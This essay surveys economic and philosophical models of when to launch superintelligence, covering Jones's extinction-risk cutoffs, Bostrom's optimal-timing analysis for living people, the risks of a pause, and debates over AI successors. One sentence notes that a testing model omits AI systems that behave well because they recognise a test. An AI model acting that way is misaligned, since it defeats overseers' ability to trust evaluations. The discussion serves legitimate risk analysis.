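A pause might never end. Permanent stagnation is an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, so it counts here as a total loss. In the illustration above, a one-year delay lowers the transition risk from 20% to about 18%, which is worthwhile only if the chance of the pause becoming permanent is below about 2%. A plan to wait the full 30 years lowers the risk much more, so it would be worthwhile up to a chance of about one in six. A short pause is less likely to become permanent, but it also reduces the transition risk by less.

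A thousand-year ban would take up only a millionth of a billion-year future, but at a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 63% chance of suffering an existential catastrophe before the ban ended. Most of this objection to a long ban would disappear if people could make the world safe by other means, such as better defences against pandemics.

A pause might also let a less careful developer take the lead. Suppose a careful developer could launch now at a 20% risk of extinction or in a year at 18%, and a reckless rival would launch at 30%. Waiting then raises the overall risk if the chance of the rival launching first is more than one in six. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

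Gan asks what a leading developer could achieve with that year. In his scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The developer could instead work only on safety at first and then follow its original development path. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to keep the danger below about 1% a month without using up the lead, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's main estimate, no plan can meet both limits. Nobody has measured this productivity, so a year may be very valuable or not nearly enough. A delay of 30 years would need the agreement of every serious rival.

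Enforcing such an agreement might require powerful institutions, and Bostrom's 2026 paper lists a drift towards totalitarianism among the ways a pause could backfire. If enforcement had a 1% chance of making the whole future 5% less valuable, the expected loss would be 0.05% of the future's value, about the same as from six months of background risk. That is small compared with the benefit of lowering the transition risk by two percentage points. But a 20% chance of losing half the future's value would be an expected loss of 10%, far more than a year of safety work gains in the illustration.

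Not all of these dangers are reasons to launch early. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists postponing advanced AI as one way to give people more time to deliberate before making permanent decisions. Whoever controls the first superintelligence may be able to make their own rule permanent, and a hurried launch leaves less time to prevent that.

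## Acceptable extinction risk in economic models

Before studying how much to spend on making AI safer, Jones (2023) asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* how dangerous AI could be and still be worth using. He imagines a planner who can use AI to make everyone much richer but might kill everyone by doing so. The planner picks whatever gives the highest expected welfare. The acceptable-risk cutoff is the highest probability of extinction at which the planner would still go ahead. The cutoffs in the 2023 paper run from about 1% to over 90%, depending mostly on how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable as people get richer and on whether AI also lengthens lives. A journal published a later version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).

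In the simplest version of Jones's model, a planner decides how many years to run an AI. Each year makes people about 10% richer and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones invented the 1% for illustration. The 10% is deliberately generous, since American growth has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, that survivors live at the new standard for ever, and that being dead has a utility of zero.

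Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g

In this model, g is the growth that the AI brings, δ is the chance that it kills everyone, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. At first, a δ of 1% is equivalent to losing 1% × 6, or 6%, of consumption, while growth adds 10%. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. The planner switches the AI off when v reaches 10, because the loss then equals the gain.

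If the danger is 2% a year, the loss is equivalent to 12% from the start, and the planner never switches the AI on. Nobody knows whether 1% or 2% is the better guess, so this version of the model can't be used to decide whether to use AI.

### How quickly extra wealth loses its value

An extra $1,000 can change the life of someone who has $5,000, but a millionaire would hardly notice it. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and they use a number, gamma (γ), to describe how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as a person's consumption rises. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar does half as much good if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

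The table shows how much welfare a person gets from a year of life at different levels of consumption. The unit is the value of one year's consumption today, and a year of life now is worth 6 of these units.

| Consumption compared with today | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 times | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 55 times | 10 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Infinite | infinite | 7 | 6.5 |

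When γ is 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit, but when γ is 2, each doubling only halves the remaining distance to a ceiling of 7.

How long the planner runs the AI depends heavily on γ. Suppose the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. With γ at 1, the planner runs it for 40 years, which makes people 55 times as rich and carries a 33% total risk of extinction. With γ at 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. With γ at 3, the planner stops after less than two and a half years, at a total risk of 2%.

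These results assume that growth stops when the planner switches the AI off. If the economy would instead grow at 2% a year anyway, and growth and danger both arrive year by year, the AI adds only eight points of growth and people have a better future to lose. With γ at 1, the planner runs the AI for 15 years if the discount rate on welfare is 4%, for 10 years if it is 2%, and not at all if it is 1%. With γ at 2, the planner switches the AI on only if the discount rate is above 7%.

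### The cutoffs for a single launch

Jones's second model more closely resembles the launch of a superintelligence. The planner either adopts AI permanently or never does, and adopting it carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows at 10% a year or becomes infinite at once. In some cases AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200 years.

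The planner adds up everyone's future welfare, giving less weight to later years. With γ at 2, the total for each person now alive is 325 without AI and 341.7 with 10% growth. The gamble breaks even when the chance of survival is 325/341.7, or 95.1%, so the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk is 4.9%.

| | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
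| 10% growth, death rate halved | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption, death rate halved | 95% | 30% | 27% |

With γ at 2, infinite consumption is worth little because it raises the welfare in a year of life only from 6 to 7. If people would otherwise stay as rich as they are now, that gain would justify an extinction risk of up to one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth would also raise welfare towards 7, only more slowly, which halves the maximum acceptable risk to 7%.

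With γ at exactly 1, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and much of the economic literature uses a γ above 1. The blogger harsimony (2024) gives about 1.5 as the value revealed by people's choices in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*. At 1.5, Jones's formula still gives a high cutoff, about 10%, for fast growth alone.

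People also differ in how much they have to gain. In the simplest version of the model, with γ at 2 and a danger of 2% a year, the average American would never switch the AI on, but someone who consumes half as much would run it until they were about 70% richer. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* reports Jones's worry that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

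The model gives everyone the same percentage growth, an assumption that one commenter in the forum discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* calls "laughably naïve". If most of the growth went to people who were already rich, it would add less welfare and the cutoffs would be lower. They would also be lower if the catastrophe might be worse than death. For example, if AI could leave humanity in a permanent dystopia as bad as the future without AI is good, the 4.9% cutoff would be 2.5%.

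### Why longer lives change the answer

Halving the death rate matters far more than making people infinitely rich. In Jones's phrase, longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units". A second television adds less to your life than the first, but another year of life at today's standard of living adds about as much as the year before. The planner is therefore weighing a chance of losing years against a chance of gaining them, and diminishing marginal utility has little effect on the choice.

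Suppose 1% of people die each year, and an AI cures enough diseases to cut this to 0.5% but adds a 0.5% yearly risk of killing everyone. Your chance of being alive in fifty years is the same with or without the AI. Jones's planner is also indifferent between the two cases, because only the total risk of death matters to the planner.

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, but acknowledges that many people would disagree and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs for acceptable risk. Each person faces the same chance of dying in both cases, but only extinction rules out a recovery. Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that reproduction can hedge against individual mortality, partly or fully depending on the assumptions, but not against extinction.

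Jones's planner misses this difference because the model fixes the birth rate. When fewer people die, the population grows faster forever, and the planner counts all the extra people. If births fell enough to keep the population on its old path, there would be fewer but longer lives. The planner's total would not rise, and the cutoff with γ at 2 would go back from 29% to 4.9%. Much of the apparent value of longer life therefore comes from having a larger population. Someone who cares about the people now alive would still count their extra years as a gain.

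### When the far future counts for more

Longtermists discount the future less than most economists do, and in Jones's model this makes them more cautious if AI's only benefit is higher consumption. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, lowering the yearly discount, including deaths and births, from 2% to 0.55% reduces the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. The cutoff approaches zero as the discount does.

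Jones explains the result by saying that an infinite future is at stake while the gain in welfare is finite. This explanation is incomplete, because the result also requires ordinary growth. If the economy would never grow without AI, infinite consumption would justify a one-in-seven risk of extinction at any discount rate. With ordinary growth, people eventually get close to the ceiling on welfare without AI, so AI gives them only a head start, which is worth less the more the far future counts.

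If AI also halves the death rate, the result reverses. With the same lower discounting, the highest extinction risk the planner would accept rises to 91%, whether γ is 2 or 3.

The reason is again population growth. Cutting the death rate from 1% to 0.5% makes the population grow half a percentage point faster every year, so after a thousand years it is about 150 times as large as it would have been. This matters little to a planner who discounts the future heavily, but it dominates the total for one who hardly discounts. In Jones's example, the total discount rate is 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it, so the future with AI counts for about eleven times as much.

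Jones anticipates the objection that endless population growth produces the result, and offers a simpler case without it. The same number of people are born each year, and each lives for a fixed number of years at a constant level of welfare. There is no discounting. If AI doubles everyone's lifespan, twice as many people are alive at any time, so the future is worth twice as much. A gamble with a 50% chance of extinction then has the same expected value as doing without AI:

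(1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1

A longtermist can therefore accept a large risk without assuming endless growth, but the cutoff is 50% rather than 91%. In lecture slides from August 2025, Jones gives a cutoff of 25% with γ at 3 and the death rate halved, which he says holds even if society does not discount later generations. A cutoff of 25% follows if people discount their own later years by 1% a year. Halving the death rate from 1% then makes a life worth a third more, so a 75% chance of the longer life is worth the same as the current life for certain.

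### If the benefits would come anyway

All these cutoffs compare AI now with no AI ever, so a planner who rejects AI permanently gives up the longer lives. Jones notes that waiting may be better while the risk can still be lowered, and that calculations like his apply once it no longer can.

The result changes a great deal if the planner can wait. Take the case with γ at 2, 10% growth and the death rate halved, and suppose the risk today is 20%. That is well below the cutoff of 29%, so the planner launches if the only alternative is never launching. But if the planner can launch next year instead, waiting is better as long as it lowers the risk to about 19.7% or less, because postponing the benefits by a year is only a small loss under the model's discounting. A risk below the cutoff therefore means that launching today is better than giving up AI, but launching later may be better still.

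Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. If ordinary research would halve the death rate in fifty years, the cutoff falls from 29% to about 20% with Jones's usual discounting, and from 91% to about 22% with the lower discounting. Even the 22% cutoff depends on the fixed birth rate, because fifty years of extra deaths leave the population about 22% smaller and it never catches up.

In the simple case where births stay constant, a delay does no such permanent damage. If humanity lasts another million years and people's lifespans would double in fifty years anyway, doubling them now justifies an extinction risk of only about one in 40,000. A longtermist should therefore accept Jones's large risks only for a benefit that lasts and that people could not get more safely later, and nobody has shown that longer life is such a benefit.

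### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?*, Scott Aaronson, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, writes that he would accept a risk of existential catastrophe of up to perhaps 2% so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as those have answers. He calls this limit his "Faust parameter", and he did not use a model to arrive at it.

One participant in the discussion of Jones's paper describes Jones as calculating the ideal Faust parameter. The comparison is useful, but Aaronson would accept the risk in exchange for knowledge, whereas Jones's planner values only consumption and years of life. Some readers also mistook Aaronson's 2% Faust parameter for a forecast. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he separately estimates a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction. He gives a similar or perhaps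 higher chance that it plays a central part in saving humanity, and on balance favours going ahead "with extreme caution".

Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. If 2% is acceptable for one release, it would seem acceptable for the next, and for every rival company's releases. After 35 releases, each with an independent 2% risk, extinction is slightly more likely than survival. To keep the total at 2% over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

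Risks allowed per month or per company add up in the same way. Gan discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project to cap the existential risk that each frontier company may run, for example at 1% a month. One company at that limit would run a risk of about 11% over a year. Four such companies would together run a risk of about 38% over the year if their risks were independent.

Under Jones's method, the cutoff for acceptable risk varies with how much each release adds. If a planner takes a series of gambles, each exactly at its cutoff, the overall chance of survival is the value of the future at the start divided by its value at the end. With γ at 2 and the usual discounting, that value starts at 325 and could never exceed 700, even if consumption were infinite and nobody died. The overall chance of survival therefore never falls below 46%, however many gambles the planner takes. There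 is no such floor if the planner accepts a fixed 2% risk per release, because the planner would then take that risk even for a release that adds almost nothing.

The floor exists only because the model limits how good the future can become. harsimony lets AI raise the birth rate as well, and notes that the cutoff then rises with population growth until society would accept nearly any risk. Applying that rule repeatedly "ensures ruin". When AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the cutoff is 52%. It falls to 8% if each additional person, like each additional dollar, counts for less than the last.

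## Delay against extinction risk when only living people count

If only living people count, the main loss from waiting for safer AI is that many of them will die before it arrives. How much risk they should accept to shorten the wait depends on what AI could do for them.

### The benefits claimed for advanced AI

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes some of the boldest promises about AI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, as Häggström describes it, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a data center" that makes a century of scientific progress in a decade. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he turns to the dangers, including misaligned systems, misuse and concentrated power, but still insists on pushing ahead. The investor Marc Andreessen claims more bluntly that slowing AI causes deaths.

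Bostrom expects a superintelligence to cure all diseases and reverse ageing, for instance by regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys. He also expects it to help people avoid wars and counter new bioweapons.

The case for these benefits is an inference, because nobody has yet launched a superintelligence. Ageing and disease are physical processes, medicine already slows some of them, and a system far better than people at research should find treatments that people have missed. This is a good reason to expect large medical gains eventually, but it is weak evidence about their size or timing. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, since new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach people around the world. Some of that delay would probably remain after a superintelligence arrived. In the forum discussion of his paper,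 Bostrom also concedes that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far.

Andreessen's claim leaves out the lives that slowing AI might save. Even if a year's delay caused all of that year's roughly 62 million deaths, the delay would still save living people on balance if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Suppose that after a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

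(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch. The quality of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. With death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400 and no change in quality of life, the limit is 97.1%. The surgery comparison uses the same reasoning.

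Bostrom also gives a much less favourable case, in which AI extends people's remaining lives from 40 years to only 60. Launching then raises life expectancy only if the risk is below 33.3%. If life also becomes twice as good, launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy only if the risk is below 66.7%.

The 97% limit also falls if the medicine is in doubt. If a successful launch has only a 10% chance of bringing the 1,400 years, and survivors otherwise keep their 40, they can expect 176 years on average and the limit is 77%. If the chance is 1%, the limit is 25%. Discounting future years also lowers the 97% limit. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today and 40 are worth about 18, so the limit is 44%.

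In the forum discussion, Bostrom says the calculation shows only that launching would raise life expectancy compared with never launching, on the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. Most people who want a pause hope to launch later, at a lower risk, rather than never.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets safety work reduce the risk by a constant proportion each year. Waiting a little longer raises life expectancy as long as the fall in risk saves more than the deaths in the meantime take away. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

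p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 10.5%. With m₀ at 2.5%, p comes to 18.6%. Starting from a 20% risk, that takes only eight months.

With the same starting risk and nearly the same rate of safety progress, Binder's model puts the best launch date about 30 years away, when the risk has fallen to about 1%. The two conditions have almost the same form, but Binder counts only dangers to humanity as a whole, at perhaps 0.1% a year, while Bostrom counts every individual's risk of dying, at 2.5% a year. Someone who dies of cancer during the wait loses the chance of a very long life, though their death hardly affects humanity's prospects.

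Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an earlier launch. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years when safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, and 3.9 years when it removes half. If safety work achieves nothing, waiting has no benefit, and launching at once raises life expectancy even at a 95% risk. The best wait is long when the risk starts high and falls slowly. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, it is about 31 years (the paper's table has 14, which a commenter identified as a typo).

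Bostrom derives the 2.5% annual death rate by assuming that people face the same risk of death every year and have 40 years left on average. But for most people the risk starts low and climbs as they age. His own figure for daily deaths comes to about 0.8% of the world's population a year, so his model overstates deaths in the first years of a delay by a factor of roughly three.

With a death rate of 0.8%, the best time to launch by Bostrom's formula is when the risk has fallen to about 6%, which takes about eleven years from a starting risk of 20%. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, so the best wait would be somewhat shorter, but still years rather than eight months. Even someone who cares only about the living therefore has more reason to wait than Bostrom's tables suggest.

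### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three complications one at a time. The table shows how long it is best to wait when safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year.

| Model | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
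| And life twice as good after launch | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And risk aversion | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it greatly reduces the value of the distant centuries people might gain but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. It can instead shorten the wait if life after the launch would be much better than life now, since an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

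A better life after the launch shortens the best wait, but only up to a point. Once the years before the launch hardly matter by comparison, the best launch date depends on the chance of living to see the launch and then surviving it. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, waiting is still best if the risk is above about 34%, however good life after the launch would be.

Risk aversion lengthens the wait further. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this aversion with a number like Jones's gamma, applied to years of life instead of money, and takes a value of 0.26 from health economics. Someone with that value would refuse the coin flip for twice as many years (after discounting) but accept it for about 2.6 times as many. Many people would surely refuse that too, so the adjustment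 is mild. Even with all three complications, someone who starts with a 50% risk launches when it has fallen to about 21%.

### A pause with the finished system

A developer can wait before building AGI, or build it and then wait before deploying it widely. Bostrom thinks waiting after it is built improves safety more, because researchers can then study the real system directly, run it in confinement and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for nearly four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. An initial risk of 20% would drop to 10.5% in the first 1.3 years, and the best pause is exactly that long. The best pause is under four months if the initial risk is 5%, and a little over six years if it is 80%.

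These lengths depend heavily on when Bostrom assumes safety progress slows down. Many of the best pauses last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the times of those slowdowns. If he assumed that fast progress continued for longer, many of the best pauses would be longer too.

When developers can also speed up the work that leads to AGI, doing so often raises life expectancy, because both the benefits and the period of rapid safety progress come sooner. Hence the paper's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means that developers should move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to slow down before full deployment.

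Moving swiftly to AGI can raise the risk, however. Suppose AGI would normally take five years, the risk today is 20%, and safety work lowers it by 5% a year. In Bostrom's model, the best plan is then to build AGI immediately, if possible, and pause for 1.3 years before launching it. Compared with the best plan that keeps to the normal schedule, this brings the launch forward by about four and a half years but raises the risk at launch from about 9.4% to 10.5%. Someone who counts all future lives should reject the faster plan, because launching earlier avoids less than half a percentage point of background risk, at 0.1% a year, which is smaller than the risk it adds.

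Slowing down after reaching AGI may not be possible either. Bostrom says the leading developer is only a few months ahead, which is too short a lead for many of the pauses he favours. If hurrying towards AGI also intensified the race, competitive pressure might prevent developers from slowing down once they got there.

Death rates around that time also matter. Systems just short of AGI might spread bioweapons or provoke a war. If the death rate doubled, the best pause for a 20% risk would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months. Good treatments for ageing would lengthen the best pause, even before anyone received them. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI with no more risk of death than ten years of waiting carries now.

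In the last model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Its starting risk is one of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best launch date therefore depends on the test results. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it makes the launch two years earlier and slightly raises the risk, because developers stop waiting for systems that keep passing. Tests improve the expected outcome in every scenario, but only because developers act on the results. The model leaves out systems that behave well because they recognise a test.

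### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date differs from person to person. If the risk again falls by 10% a year, then in Bostrom's simplest timing model someone with a 10% chance of dying each year does best if the launch comes as soon as the risk is below about 48%, while someone with a 0.5% chance does best if it waits until the risk is about 4%. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose from an early launch.

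Many theories of justice give extra weight to the worst off. Bostrom thinks this is a reason to launch sooner, because the sick and the old have less to lose and cannot wait for better odds. He thinks love for family roughly cancels out, because grandparents want a safer launch for their grandchildren while grandchildren want an earlier one for their grandparents.

The argument can favour delay if people need only a normal lifespan. Suppose that dying before seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. The young then have the strongest claims, since an early launch threatens the years they were otherwise likely to get, and the best launch date moves considerably later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would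 give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it does not show that a person's seven-hundredth year would matter as much to them as their thirtieth.

### How a pause could backfire

So far the models treat the launch date as something one person can set. In reality companies and governments want different dates, and an attempt to delay the launch may do harm in other ways. Bostrom lists more than a dozen, including these:

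- A pause comes too early, seems pointless, and makes people less willing to pause when it would help.
- Badly designed rules produce paperwork that crowds out real safety work.
- Development moves to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes.
- Computer hardware and algorithms keep improving, so that progress is explosive when the pause ends.
- One country accuses another of cheating on an agreement, and the dispute leads to conflict.
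- Campaigning for a pause turns some people violent, or drives AI companies to close ranks and sideline their safety researchers.
- A short pause hardens into a permanent ban.

The last of these could happen without anyone intending it. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to delay the launch for another few decades.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for these dangers, so we cannot conclude from the list that a pause would do more harm than good. Several of them apply only to particular kinds of pause. If the leading company pauses only until a rival catches up, no new regulator is needed. A national moratorium can last longer, but may exempt the military. An international ban with inspectors could cover the military too, but with a greater risk of becoming permanent or leading to a repressive system of control. Bostrom finds a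 pause by the leading company relatively attractive. He also accepts that calls for a pause might do good even if they fail, for example by attracting more money for safety research.

### Objections and Bostrom's replies

Critics most often object that living people care about more than their own years of life. In the forum discussion, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may even want to live in a world they understand. Häggström adds that if you asked an ordinary person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would probably think the question mad. A defender could answer that such people misunderstand their own interests. Häggström calls this answer paternalism and rejects it when pursuing a longer life carries a 95% chance that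 everyone dies.

Bostrom agrees that people have these wider preferences, but replies that concern for one's parents favours an earlier launch just as concern for one's children favours a later one, and that AI might help people understand the world better. He sets aside the wish for humanity to survive, leaving it for a separate analysis of existential risk that he has not written.

That omission matters because even a modest concern for humanity's survival changes the results substantially. One commenter re-ran the simplest timing model, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to eleven years, and people could still expect about 1,000 years of life. Every launch in Bostrom's table of cases came at least four years later. Nobody has measured the 10%, but the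 exercise shows that a small sacrifice could make the launch much safer.

Other commenters objected that the choice is too narrow, because better medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. One asked why Bostrom had put no probability on this when he admits that it could postpone the best date considerably. Bostrom answers that expensive treatments would be slow to reach most of the world. He also thinks AI might speed up the research before anyone deploys a full superintelligence, and he counts this as another reason to pause late instead of early. This is a fair reply about policy, but his main tables still assume that no such treatments arrive.

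The models also include no outcome worse than death. A commenter worried that AI might obey a few powerful people who keep everyone else in servitude forever. If a launch had some chance of giving people 1,400 years as bad as the hoped-for years are good, each percentage point of that chance would lower the acceptable extinction risk by two percentage points. A 20% chance would therefore lower the limit from 97% to 57%.

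Häggström is angriest about how people will use the paper. He calls the restriction to living people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish reckless conclusions and then disown them. The thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares, and he is shocked that it does not mention consent. Other critics noted that the paper's conclusion calls surgery the appropriate comparison without adding "if only living people matter".

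Bostrom replies that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered. He thinks ethics may be too complicated to analyse all at once, so it is useful to work out what each part implies, as he did for future generations in his earlier papers. He finds it plausible that people will quote him carelessly, as critics charge, and says he has no particular talent for staying on message. The critics are right that a paper with a memorable slogan will influence people who skip its qualifications, but this objection concerns presentation and does not affect the calculations.

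### Putting living people first

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the discussion, goes further than Bostrom. He argues that we should usually do what benefits the billions of people who are alive or soon will be. He says that if more than 10²³ possible future people each have significant weight, everyone now alive counts for almost nothing in comparison, and he refuses to take seriously any morality with that result. He would reject it even if he thought AI was more dangerous than he does.

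Barnett also argues that a government that blocks medical progress harms the people who die as a result. He compares it to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head, rather than to a scientist who retires before finding a cure. Critics answered that the comparison works only if the surgery endangers nobody else. Barnett accepts that his case for speeding up AI depends in large part on the risk being low.

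His objection to very large numbers is strong and resembles the worry about fanaticism. But one can accept it without concluding that future people count for nothing, for example by giving humanity's survival great but limited weight, as Scheffler's appeal to our attachments would suggest. Putting living people first does not by itself justify haste, because a failed launch would kill them. At realistic death rates, a 20% risk that is falling by 10% a year gives them good reason to wait for years.

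Barnett's side can point to how people behave. One commenter observed that birth rates are falling, that governments have let emissions rise for decades, and that participants in a study by Schubert and colleagues did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Bostrom thinks that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people. This shows that concern for the distant future is weak in practice, but not that people would be indifferent to extinction if they thought about it. The survey that Shulman and Thornley cite suggests that many would not be indifferent.

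### Someone unsure between the two views

Many people find something right in both views, and one way to act on that uncertainty is to multiply what is at stake on each view by one's confidence in it. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, 10¹⁴ future people living 70 years each would have 7 × 10¹⁵ years of life. Eight billion living people with 1,400 years each would have about 10¹³. Roughly 600 times as much is therefore at stake on the impersonal view, which would usually prevail even for someone only 1% confident in it. Barnett would object that this method lets the huge number of possible future people dominate the decision again. The method also assumes that a year of life is a common unit of value for both views, which a defender of the person-affecting view can deny.

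Bostrom mentions another approach, a "moral parliament" in which each view has delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it. The delegates bargain, so those whose view loses little from a compromise can concede to those whose view gains a lot. The table shows what they would bargain over if the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. It uses Bostrom's 2.5% death rate for living people and a 0.1% yearly background risk for humanity.

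| Wait | Risk at launch | Life expectancy of people now alive | Chance that humanity survives both dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1,120 years | 80% |
| 8 months | 19% | 1,121 years | 81% |
| 5 years | 12% | 1,094 years | 88% |
| 11 years | 6% | 1,006 years | 93% |
| 30 years | 1% | 677 years | 96% |

Waiting five years reduces living people's life expectancy by about 2% and raises humanity's chance of survival by eight percentage points. Delegates for the living should be willing to accept that loss, especially as the model exaggerates how many people would die in those years. The two views conflict much more over the following decades. Extending the wait from 11 years to 30 takes away a third of the remaining life expectancy and adds only three percentage points to the chance of survival. If both views have equal weight, and each outcome is measured as a share of the best possible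 outcome under that view, the best wait is about six years.

If the risk starts at only 5%, a five-year delay reduces living people's life expectancy by nearly 10% and improves humanity's chances of survival by less than two percentage points. Delegates for future generations would still want the delay, but they would have to offer living people more in return, such as public money for research on ageing. Better treatments would let living people wait longer, and faster safety research would reduce the need for delay.

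## When concern for the far future favours taking the risk

In a moral parliament, delegates for future generations would push for a long delay if they represented only future humans. But on the total view, all welfare counts, whoever has it. If AIs can have lives worth living, the delegates may represent AIs too, and those AIs could flourish even if a failed launch killed all humans. Someone who values the far future for its total welfare might therefore not favour caution at all.

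### Three futures without humans

Salon (2023) pointed out that most of us take "human extinction" to mean that our species disappears forever. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, calls this terminal extinction. *They might turn me into a luddite at this rate* (2023) quotes Torres's definitions of two narrower kinds. In final extinction, our species disappears and leaves no successors. In normative extinction, it leaves successors who lack something we consider very important, such as consciousness. Two people can therefore agree that humanity should avoid extinction even if one of them is trying to build successors that would replace our species.

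Suppose a superintelligence kills everyone. It might then break down, so that neither humans nor AIs remain. Or AIs might spread through the galaxy, either living good lives or having no experiences at all. The table shows how three kinds of people would judge these futures.

| After everyone dies | Total utilitarian | Person-affecting theorist | Defender of humanity's own survival |
|---|---|---|---|
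| No successors | Nearly all value is lost | Terrible for the people killed | What matters most is lost |
| AIs with good lives | Possibly better than human survival | Just as terrible | Still lost, with some consolation |
| AIs with no experiences | As bad as no successors, or worse | Just as terrible | Lost |

A total utilitarian might prefer an empty galaxy to one full of machines without experiences, because other intelligent life could still evolve in the empty one.

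For a person-affecting theorist, how bad extinction is depends on how it happens. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone, by honest argument, to stop having children, so that humanity fades away over 120 years. If extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, this extinction would not be bad. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, however, thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest possible crime. Torres leans towards the person-affecting answer but adds that a violent extinction would be worse than its death toll suggests, because people who knew the world was ending would lose the comforts people usually have in a disaster.

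### Hendrycks's warning

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that the utilitarian ranking endangers humanity because many people who lean towards it work at AI companies. AIs might get much more happiness than humans from the same resources, and could far outnumber them. Total wellbeing would then be highest if AIs received almost everything.

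Hendrycks cites a paper in which Shulman and Bostrom consider giving such AIs 99.99% of all resources and humans the remaining 0.01%. He compares the human share to a terrarium, though 0.01% of the stars in the Virgo Supercluster is about a billion stars. With this compromise, a utilitarian could keep humanity alive while giving up very little total wellbeing.

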